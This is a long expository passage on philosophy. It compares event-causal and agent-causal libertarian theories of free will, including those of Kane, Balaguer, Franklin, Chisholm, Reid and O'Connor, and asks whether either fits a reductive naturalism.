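# Agent causation and event causation in libertarian theories of free will, and whether either fits a reductive naturalism

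## What do the two kinds of libertarian disagree about?

In the philosophy of free will, libertarianism is the view that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. Libertarians agree that the past doesn't determine a free choice, but they disagree about what causes it. Event-causal libertarians hold that the agent's mental states and events, such as wanting something or seeing a reason to do it, cause the choice without making it inevitable. Agent-causal libertarians hold that the agent causes the choice, and that what the agent does can't be fully described as one mental event causing another. The dispute bears on whether free will can exist in a world made up of physical events and mechanisms.

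### Free will and determinism

Free will is the control over choices and actions that people need in order to be morally responsible for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), "responsible" in this debate usually means that the person deserves praise or blame simply for having done the act, whatever good the praise or blame may do. Some philosophers go further and define free will as the strongest kind of control that responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be. Others keep the two apart, since someone might believe that we have free will and still think, for other reasons, that nobody is ever responsible. Tying the two together helps in testing theories. If a theory counts a choice as free, but we would not hold the chooser responsible for it, the theory has probably left something out.

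Determinism is the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, plus a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) stresses that older writers often confused this claim about laws with the claim that every event has a cause. The difference matters here because event-causal and agent-causal libertarians both think that free choices have causes.

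Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this, and a libertarian is an incompatibilist who also believes that we have free will. A philosopher can work on libertarian theories without being a libertarian. Derk Pereboom, for example, argues that we could be free only if we were agent-causes, and that the evidence is against this.

Incompatibilists have two main complaints about determinism. The first is that it removes alternatives. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events before we were born. Incompatibilists argue that since neither of those is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed this reasoning, known as the Consequence Argument. The second complaint is that a determined agent is never the ultimate source of anything. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess,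 Diana, who assembles a zygote in a deterministic world because she knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will murder someone thirty years later. Ernie deliberates normally and acts on motives he accepts as his own. Many people nonetheless judge that he is not responsible, and incompatibilists ask what difference it would make if blind causes had produced the same zygote. Compatibilists have replies to both complaints, but the dispute between the two kinds of libertarian begins only after those replies are set aside.

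### Events, things, and causes that guarantee nothing

A stone is a thing, and the stone's striking a window is an event. Things exist, whereas events occur. They also relate differently to time, on the standard view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002). A wedding has different parts at different times, such as the vows and the dancing, so no single moment contains all of it, but the bride is wholly present at every moment. Philosophers call a thing that persists in this way a substance, which here doesn't imply a soul or a chemical. Agent-causal theorists accept that things persist this way, but some metaphysicians reject the contrast with events. W. V. Quine and David Lewis took objects to extend through time much as events do, and Nelson Goodman described an object as a "monotonous" event. If they are right, it becomes hard to say what agent-causal libertarians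 are claiming.

In everyday speech, we say that the sun causes sunburn and that water dissolves sugar. Most philosophers treat such talk as shorthand for event causation, in which the cause is an event or state, such as the arrival of ultraviolet light at the skin. In substance causation, the cause is a persisting thing, and its causing the effect does *not* reduce to causation by events. Agent causation is the special case in which the substance is an agent and the effect is an action, or an event within the action. Both kinds of libertarian can say that people cause their choices, but they disagree about whether this is shorthand for causation by events or states.

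Both also need causes that do not guarantee their effects. Until well into the twentieth century, most philosophers thought such causes were impossible. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that the idea of a cause does not include a guarantee of its effect. If you catch a contagious disease after meeting only one person who had it, you know that the meeting caused your illness, but you need not believe that it made your illness inevitable. Helen Steward's *What does Causality have to do with Necessity?* carefully examines the natural reply, which is that the meeting was only part of the cause. Together with other factors, such as how long the contact lasted, how close it was and whether you had been vaccinated, the meeting may have made the illness inevitable. Anscombe answered that it is a mere assumption that such a set of factors always exists. Steward thinks this answer is too quick, given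 how many people share the assumption.

The reply does show that familiar examples of nondeterministic causation prove less than they seem to. Smoking causes lung cancer, and some smokers never get it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out, that may be because smokers differ in their genes and circumstances, which is compatible with determinism. Only a failure of physical determinism itself would help a libertarian. A clearer example, which Anscombe borrowed from the physicist Richard Feynman, is a bomb wired to a Geiger counter beside some radioactive material. If the decays really are undetermined, whoever set up the device may cause an explosion that might never have happened, given exactly the same past and the same laws.

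### Leo's decision

*Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Leo, who is deliberating whether to tell the truth or lie. He sees reasons for each and intends to decide now. The past and the laws of nature give each decision some chance of occurring. He decides to tell the truth.

On an event-causal account, Leo's recognising the reasons for honesty, together with his intention to make up his mind, caused his decision. Given the same history, his recognising the reasons for lying might at that moment have caused a decision to lie instead. Leo caused his decision only in the sense that those events caused it. This is agency reductionism, the view that an agent's causing something is nothing more than mental states and events involving the agent causing it.

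Event-causal libertarians hold that free actions have causes. On their view, Leo's reasons caused his decision to tell the truth, although the probability of their doing so was less than one. The reasons did not merely make the decision probable and leave it uncaused. The events must also cause the action in the right way. An assassin's accomplice might want to drop his cigarette because he believes that this is the signal to shoot, and the thought might unnerve him so much that the cigarette slips from his fingers. His desire and belief would have caused the drop, yet he would not exactly have *done* it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will concedes that spelling out "the right way" has proved very difficult. Compatibilists who explain action in terms of mental causes have the same problem.

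On an agent-causal account, Leo caused the decision, and his causing it does not consist in any event's causing it. His reasons still matter, though agent-causal theorists disagree about how. Most, including Timothy O'Connor, hold that the agent is the only cause of what the agent directly brings about. Randolph Clarke allows reasons to be causes too, as does the encyclopedia's version of the story. In that version, Leo's recognising the reasons for honesty nondeterministically causes the decision, but by natural law it does so only if Leo also causes it. On either view, Leo is the origin of the decision in a strict sense, because he is a cause that is itself uncaused. His birth and his waking up that morning had causes, but those are events, whereas Leo is a substance, and a substance cannot be an effect.

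The two accounts of Leo's decision can agree on his history, his reasons, his options and (at least on the mixed version) the probability of each outcome. They differ over what his control consists in. The event-causal libertarian says that Leo controls the decision because the right events in him produce it. The agent-causal libertarian replies that those events left more than one option open, so something still had to settle the matter, that is, to determine and make the difference to which option occurred. On this view, Leo himself settled it, and a list of events in him omits him as a cause. To the event-causal libertarian, this looks like a demand for a second, more obscure cause when the first was already Leo's own.

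A third group of libertarians explains control without causation. Noncausal theorists such as Ginet and Hugh McCann hold that Leo's decision can be free without having a cause or any internal causal structure. When philosophers believed that every cause necessitates its effect, anyone who wanted undetermined choices had to say something like this. Ginet has a newer reason. He argues that if earlier events cause a decision nondeterministically, chance determines whether it occurs, and it is not up to Leo. Ginet thinks the decision is Leo's doing because it has an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to Leo as if he were directly making it happen. McCann thinks it is Leo's doing because a decision is by its own nature both intentional and spontaneous. The standard objection is that neither answer explains control. Ginet himself allows that direct brain stimulation could produce an event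 with the actish feel in a person with no relevant desire or intention, and such an event hardly looks like that person's exercise of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same objection to McCann's built-in intentionality. McCann must then rely on spontaneity to explain control, and he holds that spontaneity cannot be reduced to anything else. Agent-causal libertarians can push this objection only so far, since they also rely on something irreducible, but theirs is at least a way of producing a result. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, distinguishes noncausalists from event-causal and agent-causal libertarians, who take control to be necessarily causal.

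### Four grades of naturalism

Rejecting determinism is compatible with naturalism if naturalism means that we can explain what people do in the same kind of way as everything else, by events, natural processes and laws, since those laws may be probabilistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism defines naturalism this way. But philosophers also use the word for stricter and looser positions, and the prospects of each libertarian theory depend heavily on which one is meant.

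Reductive naturalism is the strictest form of naturalism. Its defenders hold that everything, including agents and what they do, is nothing over and above physical entities and processes, which in principle explain it. On this view, causes are physical events and processes. Leo's recognising a reason can be a cause because it is itself an event or process in his brain. Leo himself can be called a cause only in the way the sun can, as shorthand for events involving him. Reductive naturalists usually also accept causal closure, the thesis that physical causes are enough to account for every physical event that has a cause, or at least for its probability.

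Nonreductive physicalists agree that the world has no non-physical ingredients and that the physical facts fix the mental ones. But they deny that a kind of mental state is identical with a kind of brain state, often arguing that quite different physical arrangements could realise the same belief. So they count mental events and states as causes alongside the physical ones that realise them. Jaegwon Kim pressed the well-known worry that the physical causes leave nothing for the mental ones to do. Since these additional causes are still events and states, an event-causal libertarian can use them, but an agent-causal libertarian needs a different kind of cause.

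A naturalism of irreducible causal powers starts from a different idea of causation. Followers of David Hume try to explain causation by regular patterns among events. Neo-Aristotelians say that things have causal powers, which are capacities to produce certain effects in certain conditions, and that these powers are basic features of the world. Since things have and exercise these powers, things are causes. Some neo-Aristotelians think that all causation is fundamentally causation by substances, while others, including Steward, think that substances and events can both be causes, with neither more fundamental than the other. On either view, Leo's causing his decision is no exception to how nature works, because electrons and oak trees cause things too. But if electrons are also causes, and may even be undetermined causes of what they do, then being a substance that causes things cannot be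 what makes Leo free.

"Irreducible" in that context means only that powers are not patterns among events. Strong emergentists make the further claim that some complex wholes can do more than their parts and arrangement account for, and that these wholes are causes in their own right. If a person is such a whole, Leo might have a decision-making power that even a full description of his neurons and their connections would not explain. By using it he might change what the neurons do, which would be top-down causation. Strong emergentists can still call themselves naturalists, because they need no souls and can hold that the new powers arise when matter is organised in the right way. A reductive naturalist will answer that they have kept the word "naturalist" but given up the claim that mattered, which is that the physical parts and processes explain everything else.

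## What must happen in a free choice, on the event-causal account?

Event-causal libertarians all hold that a free act requires at least one nondeterministic cause in the process that produces it, but they disagree about where. Before acting, someone may think of various considerations, judge that one option is best, and then decide. Deliberative accounts put the indeterminism among the thoughts that lead to the judgement, while centred accounts put it at the decision itself. The location matters because indeterminism in the wrong place might be useless, or might even reduce the control the agent would otherwise have had.

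### Chance in what comes to mind

Suppose that while Leo is deliberating, it is undetermined whether he will remember how badly a friend took an earlier lie. He does remember, judges that honesty is best, and decides to tell the truth. Alfred Mele's proposal, developed in the 1990s, allows Leo's judgement to determine his decision, and his decision to determine his action. It requires only that it be undetermined which of his beliefs come to mind as he deliberates.

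The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Mele restricts this to beliefs whose coming to mind Leo would not control even if determinism were true. Nobody chooses which memories surface, so Leo loses little or nothing if chance plays a part. He keeps what Mele calls proximal control, because his decision still comes fairly directly from his judgement. He also gains ultimate control, because events outside him were never enough to guarantee the decision in advance. Diana, the goddess in Mele's zygote story, could then no longer be sure what her creature would do thirty years later.

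Laura Ekstrom once defended a similar account. She used "preference" to mean a desire formed by critically evaluating what is good, and she counted forming one as an action. Ekstrom required indeterminism only in the forming of preferences. The considerations Leo weighs cause his preference for honesty nondeterministically, and that preference may then determine his decision. She also held that a person *is* their preferences and reflectively held beliefs, together with the faculty of forming them. So when Leo's preference determines his decision, part of Leo determines it, and he could have prevented this by not forming the preference.

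On both accounts, a decision can count as free even if earlier events determine it and those events don't result from any free action. Leo doesn't freely remember his friend's reaction; it just comes to him. Forming a preference is at least something he does, but Ekstrom could not count it as free by her own standard, since a free preference would need an earlier preference behind it, and so on without end. Incompatibilists usually accept that if neither an event nor its leading to a certain decision is up to you, the decision isn't up to you either. Arguments for incompatibilism often rely on a principle like this. Deliberative theorists apparently have to reject it, and the encyclopedia asks whether they still have a good reason to be incompatibilists.

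They have some reason, since their accounts stop Diana from planning a life in advance. But a libertarian persuaded by the Consequence Argument can hardly accept that a stray memory may determine what Leo decides. Ekstrom has since criticised her earlier account and adopted a centred one.

### Trying to make both choices

Robert Kane's centred theory is the most widely discussed. (Kane now rejects the label "event-causal", though it is not clear that he thinks agency ever involves more than causation by events.) He allows some free acts to be determined. An honest woman may be unable to tell a certain lie and still be ultimately responsible for telling the truth, if her honesty came partly from earlier undetermined actions for which she was ultimately responsible. Kane calls these earlier actions *self-forming actions*. Čeč, in *The Disappearing Agent*, quotes him as saying that they happen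 when we are "torn between competing visions of what we should do or become".

Kane's main example is moral conflict. Someone believes that she ought to do one thing but is tempted to do another, so she makes an effort of will to resist. Kane holds that the strength of this effort is indeterminate, much as a particle may lack a precise position and momentum. This can leave it undetermined whether the effort overcomes the temptation, just as it can be undetermined whether the particle gets through a barrier. Whichever option she chooses, she must choose it for a reason, without coercion or compulsion, and must want to act on that reason more than on any competing one. She must also have been able to meet these conditions in choosing at least one alternative. On Kane's view, we set our wills in the act of deciding, so she doesn't have this stronger want beforehand.

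Kane has to explain why the choice is the woman's doing if it might have gone the other way. He compares her to a man who hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, the man may well be responsible for breaking it if he succeeds, because that is what he was trying to do. But this helps only when the woman resists temptation. If she gives in, she has failed at what she was trying to do. In his later work, Kane therefore has her try to make both the moral choice and the self-interested one at the same time, so that she succeeds at something she was trying to do whichever she makes.

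This is hard to believe. People try to decide *whether* to do something, but it is unclear what it would mean to try to decide *to* do it. It also doesn't seem rational to try to make two choices that obviously exclude each other. Even if we do make such efforts, they must themselves be free. The man breaks the tabletop freely only because he freely tried to break it. So Kane also has to explain what makes the woman's efforts free.

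Kane answers that her earlier free choices have shaped these efforts, and that she endorses the choice when one of them succeeds. But endorsing a choice afterwards cannot make her responsible for having made it, and someone making a first self-forming choice has no earlier ones that could have shaped her efforts. Kane says that people are responsible for these first efforts too, but apart from the endorsement he doesn't explain how. If an effort can be free without a further effort behind it, a choice presumably can be as well, in which case the doubled efforts don't help explain how a choice can be free.

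### Ralph's move to New York

Mark Balaguer's theory is much simpler. In *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010), he imagines Ralph, who has always lived in Mayberry, North Carolina. If Ralph stays, he can marry Robbi Anna and probably become manager of the local Der Wienerschnitzel. If he moves to New York, he hopes to play football for the Giants and star on Broadway. He deliberates for days and cannot tell which set of reasons is stronger, but he has to give an answer, and in the end he just decides to go.

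Balaguer calls this a torn decision. Ralph has reasons for each option, has no view about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. It differs from stepping into one of two lifts that arrive together, because Ralph cares a great deal which option he takes. Torn decisions can also be small. Jane, with a waiter standing over her, can't decide between tiramisu and a fruit plate, and orders the tiramisu.

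Ralph's decision resembles one of Kane's self-forming actions, but it need not involve any effort of will, and Jane's choice of dessert is unlikely to shape her character. More importantly, Kane defines self-forming actions as undetermined, so it is an open question whether there are any. Balaguer defines torn decisions by how they feel, so we know from experience that we make them. Whether any of them are undetermined is an empirical question, and Balaguer thinks nobody yet has good evidence either way.

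Balaguer holds that Ralph's choice is fully free only if it is wholly undetermined, meaning that each option has a probability of about 0.5 at the moment of choice, given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature. These probabilities must match how evenly balanced his reasons feel to him, and nothing else may significantly influence which option he chooses. It can still be determined that he will make a choice and that it will be one of these two places. If an unconscious compulsion raised the probability of New York to 0.8, his choice would be partly determined, and at best partly free.

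Kane mostly tried to show that an undetermined choice *could* be free. In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) makes the stronger claim that a torn decision *is* free if it is undetermined in this way. Ralph's choice is conscious, intentional and purposeful, and it feels to him like choosing. His own reasons cause it nondeterministically. At the moment of choice, nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought significantly influences which option he takes. So Ralph did it, and nothing made him do it, which Balaguer thinks is enough for Ralph to have authored and controlled the decision. The indeterminism guarantees the absence of an outside influence that would have destroyed this control, but it doesn't produce the control itself.

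A reductive naturalist could accept this whole account, since Balaguer assumes that every human decision is a neural event. The account is weaker on the role of Ralph's reasons. They explain very well why he chose New York or Mayberry rather than Chicago, but they don't obviously explain why he chose New York over Mayberry, because they supported both equally.

Balaguer's own remarks on causation make this worse. He argues that Ralph's reasons probabilistically caused the choice because different reasons would have changed the probabilities. Without his dream of playing football, for instance, Ralph might have been less likely to move. But in *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane*, Balaguer (2012) allows that probabilistic causation may be just the deterministic causation of probabilities. Ralph's reasons would then cause each option to have a probability of 0.5, and beyond that, nothing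 would cause him to choose New York. Balaguer is content to call the result a hybrid of event-causal and noncausal libertarianism. An event-causal libertarian who thinks control consists in causation should be less content. Critics say that on this view, where Ralph ends up living is a matter of luck.

### Franklin's minimal theory

Christopher Evan Franklin's *A Minimal Libertarianism* (2018) does not require even torn decisions. Franklin takes the most plausible compatibilist theory, which already explains actions by the agent's mental states, and adds only that those states nondeterministically cause the agent's basic actions, such as decisions. The theory is minimal because it needs no further additions, such as special efforts of will or irreducible agent causation. Franklin defends it on the assumption that agency reductionism is true, though by the end of the book he is unsure that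 it is. He also doesn't argue that the required indeterminism exists.

Franklin looks at the pleas people make when blamed to find out what responsibility requires. Some people argue that their act was not wrong. Young children and the insane are exempt from blame because they lack *normative competence*, the abilities needed to understand moral reasons and to regulate one's behaviour by them. A competent person may still have an excuse, and Franklin thinks excuses work by showing that the person had no reasonable opportunity to avoid the act. So responsibility requires both ability and opportunity.

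Davies, in a review of *A Minimal Libertarianism*, illustrates the difference between ability and opportunity with Anne, who is on an aeroplane with no piano. Anne still has the ability to play the piano, but not the opportunity. Abilities in this sense are stable features of a person, which survive sleep and even being knocked unconscious. Franklin therefore agrees with many compatibilists that determinism would leave us the ability to do otherwise, but he argues that it would take away the opportunity.

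The distinction between ability and opportunity gives odd results in some cases. David breaks a promise to return a friend's books because an irresistible addictive desire makes him go to a drug deal instead. According to Franklin, David keeps the ability to control himself but loses the opportunity to return the books, since addiction is like a physical constraint. Davies thinks ordinary people might say the reverse, that David has the opportunity because he has a car and can drive, but is unable to conquer the desire. This disagreement matters little, because Franklin's use of "opportunity" is partly stipulative. He uses the word for what other philosophers call a specific ability, which is roughly being able to do something here and now.

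### The No Opportunity Argument

Franklin's definition says that you have the opportunity to do something at a time if and only if there is a possible world in which you do it then and everything else is the same, except for events that depend on your doing it. If your doing it would require any other change, you face what he calls a *decisive obstacle*. Suppose that determinism is true and that Leo decides at noon to tell the truth. The argument then goes like this:

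1. Leo has the opportunity to do otherwise at noon only if there is a possible world in which he does otherwise then, and in which everything that doesn't depend on his doing otherwise is the same.
2. The past and the laws of nature do not depend on what Leo does at noon, so they must be the same in that world.
3. Given determinism, that past and those laws entail that Leo decides at noon to tell the truth.
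4. So there is no such world, and Leo has no opportunity to do otherwise.

Since blame requires an opportunity to avoid the act, Franklin concludes that determinism would rule out both responsibility and free will. Some compatibilists who follow Hume would dispute the second step's claim about laws. If laws only summarise what happens, they may depend partly on what people like Leo do. Davies is unsure how much Franklin's argument improves on the Consequence Argument, and Franklin admits that his argument needs more work.

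In his review of *A Minimal Libertarianism*, Clarke raises a problem that doesn't depend on determinism. Sam's neighbour needs his help, but Sam doesn't care. He would help only if he first took an interest, which he is able to do in time. Any world in which he helps must therefore differ from the actual one in that he takes an interest, which is neither his helping nor a result of it. By Franklin's definition, then, Sam has no opportunity to help. Ann promises to buy milk on her way home but forgets, although she is able to remember. She buys the milk only in worlds where she first remembers it, so she too lacks the opportunity. A closed road would be a real obstacle for Ann, but Clarke insists that "I don't care" and "I forgot" are not excuses. People do sometimes forgive forgetting, so Sam's case is clearer.

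Franklin sometimes suggests a looser definition, on which a required change is no obstacle if it would be an exercise of the person's agency or would depend on one. That might help with Sam, if taking an interest is something he can do, but not with Ann, who could have remembered the milk without doing anything to make herself remember.

Franklin could loosen the definition further, but that would be risky for an incompatibilist. If Ann can have an opportunity that she would take only if her earlier thoughts had been different, a compatibilist will ask why Leo can't have one too when determinism is true, since he might also have decided differently if his earlier thoughts had been different. The cases of Sam and Ann are therefore a serious problem for Franklin's argument that free will requires indeterminism. They are less of a problem for his account of free choice, which a libertarian could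 accept while relying on the Consequence Argument instead.

### Four conditions for a free choice

On Franklin's theory, a person is directly free in doing something at a given time, and directly responsible for it, if and only if the following conditions hold:

- (i) The person was normatively competent with respect to that action at that time.
- (ii) It was a basic action.
- (iii) The person's reasons for it brought it about in the right way.
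- (iv) Given the past and the laws of nature up to that time, those reasons might not have caused it.

"Directly" means that the freedom of the action doesn't come from the freedom of some other action.

Leo's decision can satisfy all four. He understands why honesty matters and can regulate his behaviour accordingly, so he is competent. His decision is a basic action, because he doesn't make it by doing something else. (Telling the truth is not basic, since he does it by speaking, but it may inherit its freedom from the decision.) His recognition of the reasons for honesty causes the decision in the ordinary way, unlike the way nerves made the assassin's accomplice drop his cigarette. With exactly the same history and laws, that recognition might not have caused the decision.

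Unlike Ralph, Leo doesn't have to feel torn. He may think honesty is clearly the better option, as long as there is some chance that he won't decide on it. If his judgement determined his decision, as Mele's proposal allows, he would fail condition (iv). Franklin puts the indeterminism at the basic action so that people have an opportunity to exercise their self-control in more than one way. Philosophers dispute whether this gives Leo any more control than he could have on a compatibilist account.

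As it stands, condition (iv) is too easy to satisfy. Clarke imagines an agent whose reasons might have killed her instantly instead of causing her action, and the past and the laws left open no other alternative. In that position, Leo would meet condition (iv), because his reasons might not have caused his decision. But he could not have decided to lie, or even have held off deciding.

Franklin also describes the requirement as an opportunity to refrain from exercising one's powers of self-control as one actually does, and as an opportunity to exercise them in more than one way, "e.g., by not exercising them at all". Clarke objects that these formulations are not equivalent to condition (iv), and that not exercising a power is not a way of exercising it. He suspects that Franklin really means the opportunity to exercise one's powers in more than one way, which would rule out the fatal case.

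Condition (iv) also doesn't specify how large the chance of a different outcome must be. Balaguer describes people whose desires cause their choices with a probability of at least 0.9999999. He denies that this is a libertarian kind of freedom, because the indeterminism has nothing to do with what makes the choices theirs. Yet these people could meet condition (iv). Franklin might reply that people can have an opportunity they are very unlikely to take, and that seems right for an honest person who has the opportunity to steal. But if one chance in ten million makes the difference between being responsible and not, libertarians need to explain why so small a chance matters so much.

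Clarke also asks whether people must have had an opportunity to avoid *blame*, not just the act they did. If Leo's only options were two lies, he could have avoided the one he told only by telling the other. It isn't clear that Franklin's conditions rule this out.

The hardest case for Franklin involves manipulation. Someone interferes with a middle-aged woman's mind and changes her so much that, at a certain moment, she can do only one of two things, both of which she would have found unthinkable before. She still has the abilities that make up normative competence, and it is undetermined which of the two she will do. She seems to meet all of Franklin's conditions, even with the fourth repaired, but it is doubtful that she is responsible. Libertarians often use such cases against compatibilists, as with Diana and Ernie, and here the indeterminism makes no obvious difference. Franklin could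 add a condition about how people come by their values, and his theory would remain minimal if the best compatibilist theory already had one. But then a compatibilist could give the same answer, and the indeterminism would not help solve the problem.

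## What does the agent-causal account add?

Franklin's theory explains what Leo does by the same causes a compatibilist would cite, except that these causes don't guarantee their effect. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Clarke distinguishes two things people want from free will: having more than one option open, and having a positive power to determine which option they take. If incompatibilists are right, indeterminism gives Leo open options he could not otherwise have. But it adds no cause, so it seems to add nothing to his power to determine what he does. Agent-causal libertarians add Leo himself as a cause.

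Event-causal libertarians can also say that Leo causes his decision. Kane, whom Clarke quotes in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*, accepts agent causation in this everyday sense but rejects the irreducible kind, which he writes with a hyphen as "agent-causation".

### Chisholm's argument by elimination

Roderick Chisholm revived the idea of agent causation in his lecture *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964). Suppose that one man shoots another. Chisholm argues that if an event outside the shooter's power caused the shooting, he could not have refrained, whether that event was a hypnotist's command or a desire of his own. A weak-willed man who gives in to an overwhelming desire is no more responsible than a badly built dam that breaks in a flood. (If he was responsible for having the desire, we have to ask the same question about how he acquired it.) But if nothing caused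 the shooting, nobody was responsible for it. Chisholm concludes that at least one event in a responsible act has a cause that is not an event, and that this cause can only be the man himself.

Chisholm's argument doesn't address event-causal libertarianism, because he assumes that any event that causes an act makes it inevitable. An agent-causal libertarian also has to show that nondeterministic event causes don't give Leo enough control, and Chisholm doesn't try to show this.

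Chisholm's conclusion is attractive in its own right, though. Leo's recognising the reasons for honesty had causes, which had their own causes, and so on back to before he was born. If Leo himself is the cause, the series seems to stop with him, since a substance can't be an effect. Chisholm says that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved", and admits that some would reserve this privilege for God. Timothy O'Connor, in *Agent Causation* (1995), prefers the more modest "not wholly moved movers".

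It may be possible for something to cause a person. A review of Clarke's book *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2003) suggests that if a human being begins to exist at conception, then events involving the parents may cause that human being at that moment. An agent-causal libertarian can probably concede this, because causing Leo to exist is very different from causing him to tell the truth. Leo is the origin of his decision only if nothing makes him cause that decision, and the difference between things and events isn't enough to guarantee this.

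### Reid's active power

Thomas Reid worked out a view of this kind in 1788, in reply to Hume. *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* defines a moral agent's liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will". By this definition, someone acted freely if he had both the power to will what he did and the power not to will it.

This definition rests on a general theory of causes. Reid held that every change has an efficient cause, which is a being with the power to produce it. That being may be the thing that changes or something else. Reid called this power *active power* and its use *exertion*. Every change requires both, because a power that nobody exerts has no effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* adds that an agent with active power can either produce the action or refrain, and that which of these happens is up to the agent.

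Most things we call causes are not causes by this standard. Night always comes before day but does not cause it. A sailor who asks what causes the tides may learn that high water comes a certain number of hours after the moon crosses the meridian. This is all he needs to know, but Reid thinks he has learned only a regularity. For Reid, even the laws of nature are just the rules that some unknown cause follows. He thinks we can conceive of active power only as something a being exerts with will and understanding, and that we probably get the idea from our own voluntary efforts.

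So agent causation was no exception to the rest of nature for Reid. It was the only real causation there was. Few philosophers would now follow him in doubting that the moon causes the tides, and once mindless things and events count as causes, causation by persons starts to look like an odd extra. (Scholars disagree about whether Reid was an agent-causalist in the modern sense, as Buckareff notes in *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*.)

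### The staff, the hand and the man

Chisholm accepted that events cause other events, so he needed two kinds of causation. He called causation by an event *transeunt* and causation by an agent *immanent*, adapting a pair of medieval terms. In his example, taken from Aristotle, a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. The hand's motion causes the staff's motion, which causes the stone's, and both are cases of transeunt causation. Physiologists can trace the causes back from the hand to the muscles, and from the muscles to the brain. But at some point, Chisholm says, there is an event, presumably in the brain, that the man causes and that no other event causes.

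One objection is that the man moves his hand but does nothing to his brain, which he may not even know he has. Chisholm replies with A. I. Melden's distinction between doing something and making something happen. When a man picks up a staff, he also makes air particles move, a shadow shift and some blades of grass spring free of pressure, perhaps without knowing it. He can make a brain event happen just as unknowingly. The difference is that the staff's motion causes the air to move, whereas the brain event causes the staff to move.

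Chisholm found another objection harder to answer. If the man causes the brain event without undergoing any change, it is hard to say how this differs from the event's simply happening, since there is no further event in him and the brain event looks the same either way. Chisholm answers that the man caused the event in one case and not in the other, and that nothing more informative can be said. He adds that event causation faces the same problem. If someone asks how one event's causing another differs from its merely coming first, we can only say that in one case it was the cause.

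This reply only partly succeeds. Event causation may be just as hard to define, but we usually know what would count as evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tony, who goes out to buy chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. Without her request he would not have gone, and if she had asked for carrot cake he would have bought that instead. Leo is not related to his decision in this way. He would have been there whichever decision he made, so we can't trace the difference between telling the truth and lying to whether the cause was present.

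Some supporters admit the difficulty. Richard Taylor, who defended agent causation from the 1960s onwards, called it strange and even mysterious. O'Connor and Clarke have tried to make it less so. If causation is a basic feature of the world and not just a pattern among events, we may be able to understand the idea of a person causing something as well as we understand the idea of an event causing it. O'Connor treats them as two kinds of one primitive idea, which he calls causal production. He doesn't think the agent must be a soul, and argues in *Agent-Causal Theories of Freedom* that the theory may instead require emergent causal powers. These arguments make agent causation easier to understand, but they give us no reason to believe that it exists.

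### Does Leo cause his own causing?

The oldest objection to theories like Reid's, which he traces to Hobbes, is that they lead to an infinite regress. If freedom is the power to act as we will, then freedom to will must be the power to will as we will, which would require an earlier act of will, and another before that, without end. Reid replies that by moral liberty he means freedom from necessity in the will itself, rather than the power to act as we will, which a prisoner regains when his chains come off. He argues that a determination of the will is an effect, caused either by the person or by some other being. If the person causes it, no earlier act of will is needed.

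But Reid's principles threaten another regress. He says that every change needs a cause, and that every cause must exert its power. If Leo's exertion is a change, he must produce it by a further exertion, and that one by another. If it is not a change, it's hard to see what it is. Chisholm avoids the regress by denying that the agent does anything to cause the brain event. He also says that nothing causes us to cause what we do. But then a critic can ask why the causing is up to Leo if nothing brings it about.

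O'Connor's answer depends on what he takes an action to be. For Chisholm and Taylor, an action was the first event that the agent caused. O'Connor thinks it is the agent's *causing* of an event. When Leo decides to tell the truth, he causes himself to have an intention to tell it. His decision consists of both the causing and the intention, so strictly speaking he causes the intention but not the decision. Clarke quotes O'Connor's remark that producing events within himself seems to be "my activity par excellence".

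If this is right, Leo exercises control in causing the intention, so he doesn't need to do something else first to bring that causing about. Every theory has to stop at some point like this. On an event-causal theory, Leo exercises control when his reasons cause his decision in the right way, and he doesn't first have to make them cause it. So the regress is no worse for the agent-causal libertarian than for anyone else, provided that the idea of a person causing an intention is intelligible.

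O'Connor also argues that nothing *could* cause Leo's causing of his intention. When a cue ball hits the eight ball and makes it move, you bring about the whole sequence by bringing about the collision. O'Connor thinks that, in general, you trigger one thing's causing another by causing the first. But when Leo causes his intention, the first thing is Leo, who is not an event, so there is nothing for an earlier event to trigger. If this argument worked, it would show from the nature of agent causation alone that earlier events can't determine what agents do.

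Murray, in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*, is not convinced that agent causation requires indeterminism. He asks why a thing that isn't an event, if it can be a cause, can't also be an effect. Leo's parents, or God, might have caused him. O'Connor could reply that causing Leo to exist would not be enough to make him form this intention. But lighting a stove isn't enough to boil water either, until someone puts a pot of water on it. O'Connor must say that no circumstances could similarly make causing Leo to exist enough to produce his intention. Murray points out that O'Connor has defined the properties behind agent causation so that they make a free act possible without ever necessitating it. The indeterminism is therefore a stipulation that the argument does not support. O'Connor is free to define his theory this way, but other philosophers think that a person could be a fundamental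 cause even if determinism were true.

### Deciding for a reason

If Leo alone causes his intention, his reasons do not cause it. Yet people do things *for* reasons, and any plausible theory has to explain what this amounts to. Chisholm borrowed Leibniz's phrase that motives "incline without necessitating", and explained it with a story about an official who would never ask for a bribe but who, if he learned that someone was leaving $10,000 in cash behind his garage, could not make himself prevent it. According to Chisholm, the official's motive inclines him without necessitating because he can resist seeking the bribe but can't resist allowing it. This is an odd account of inclination, because the motive *does* necessitate his letting the money arrive. It does not show how a motive could bear on a choice that is still open.

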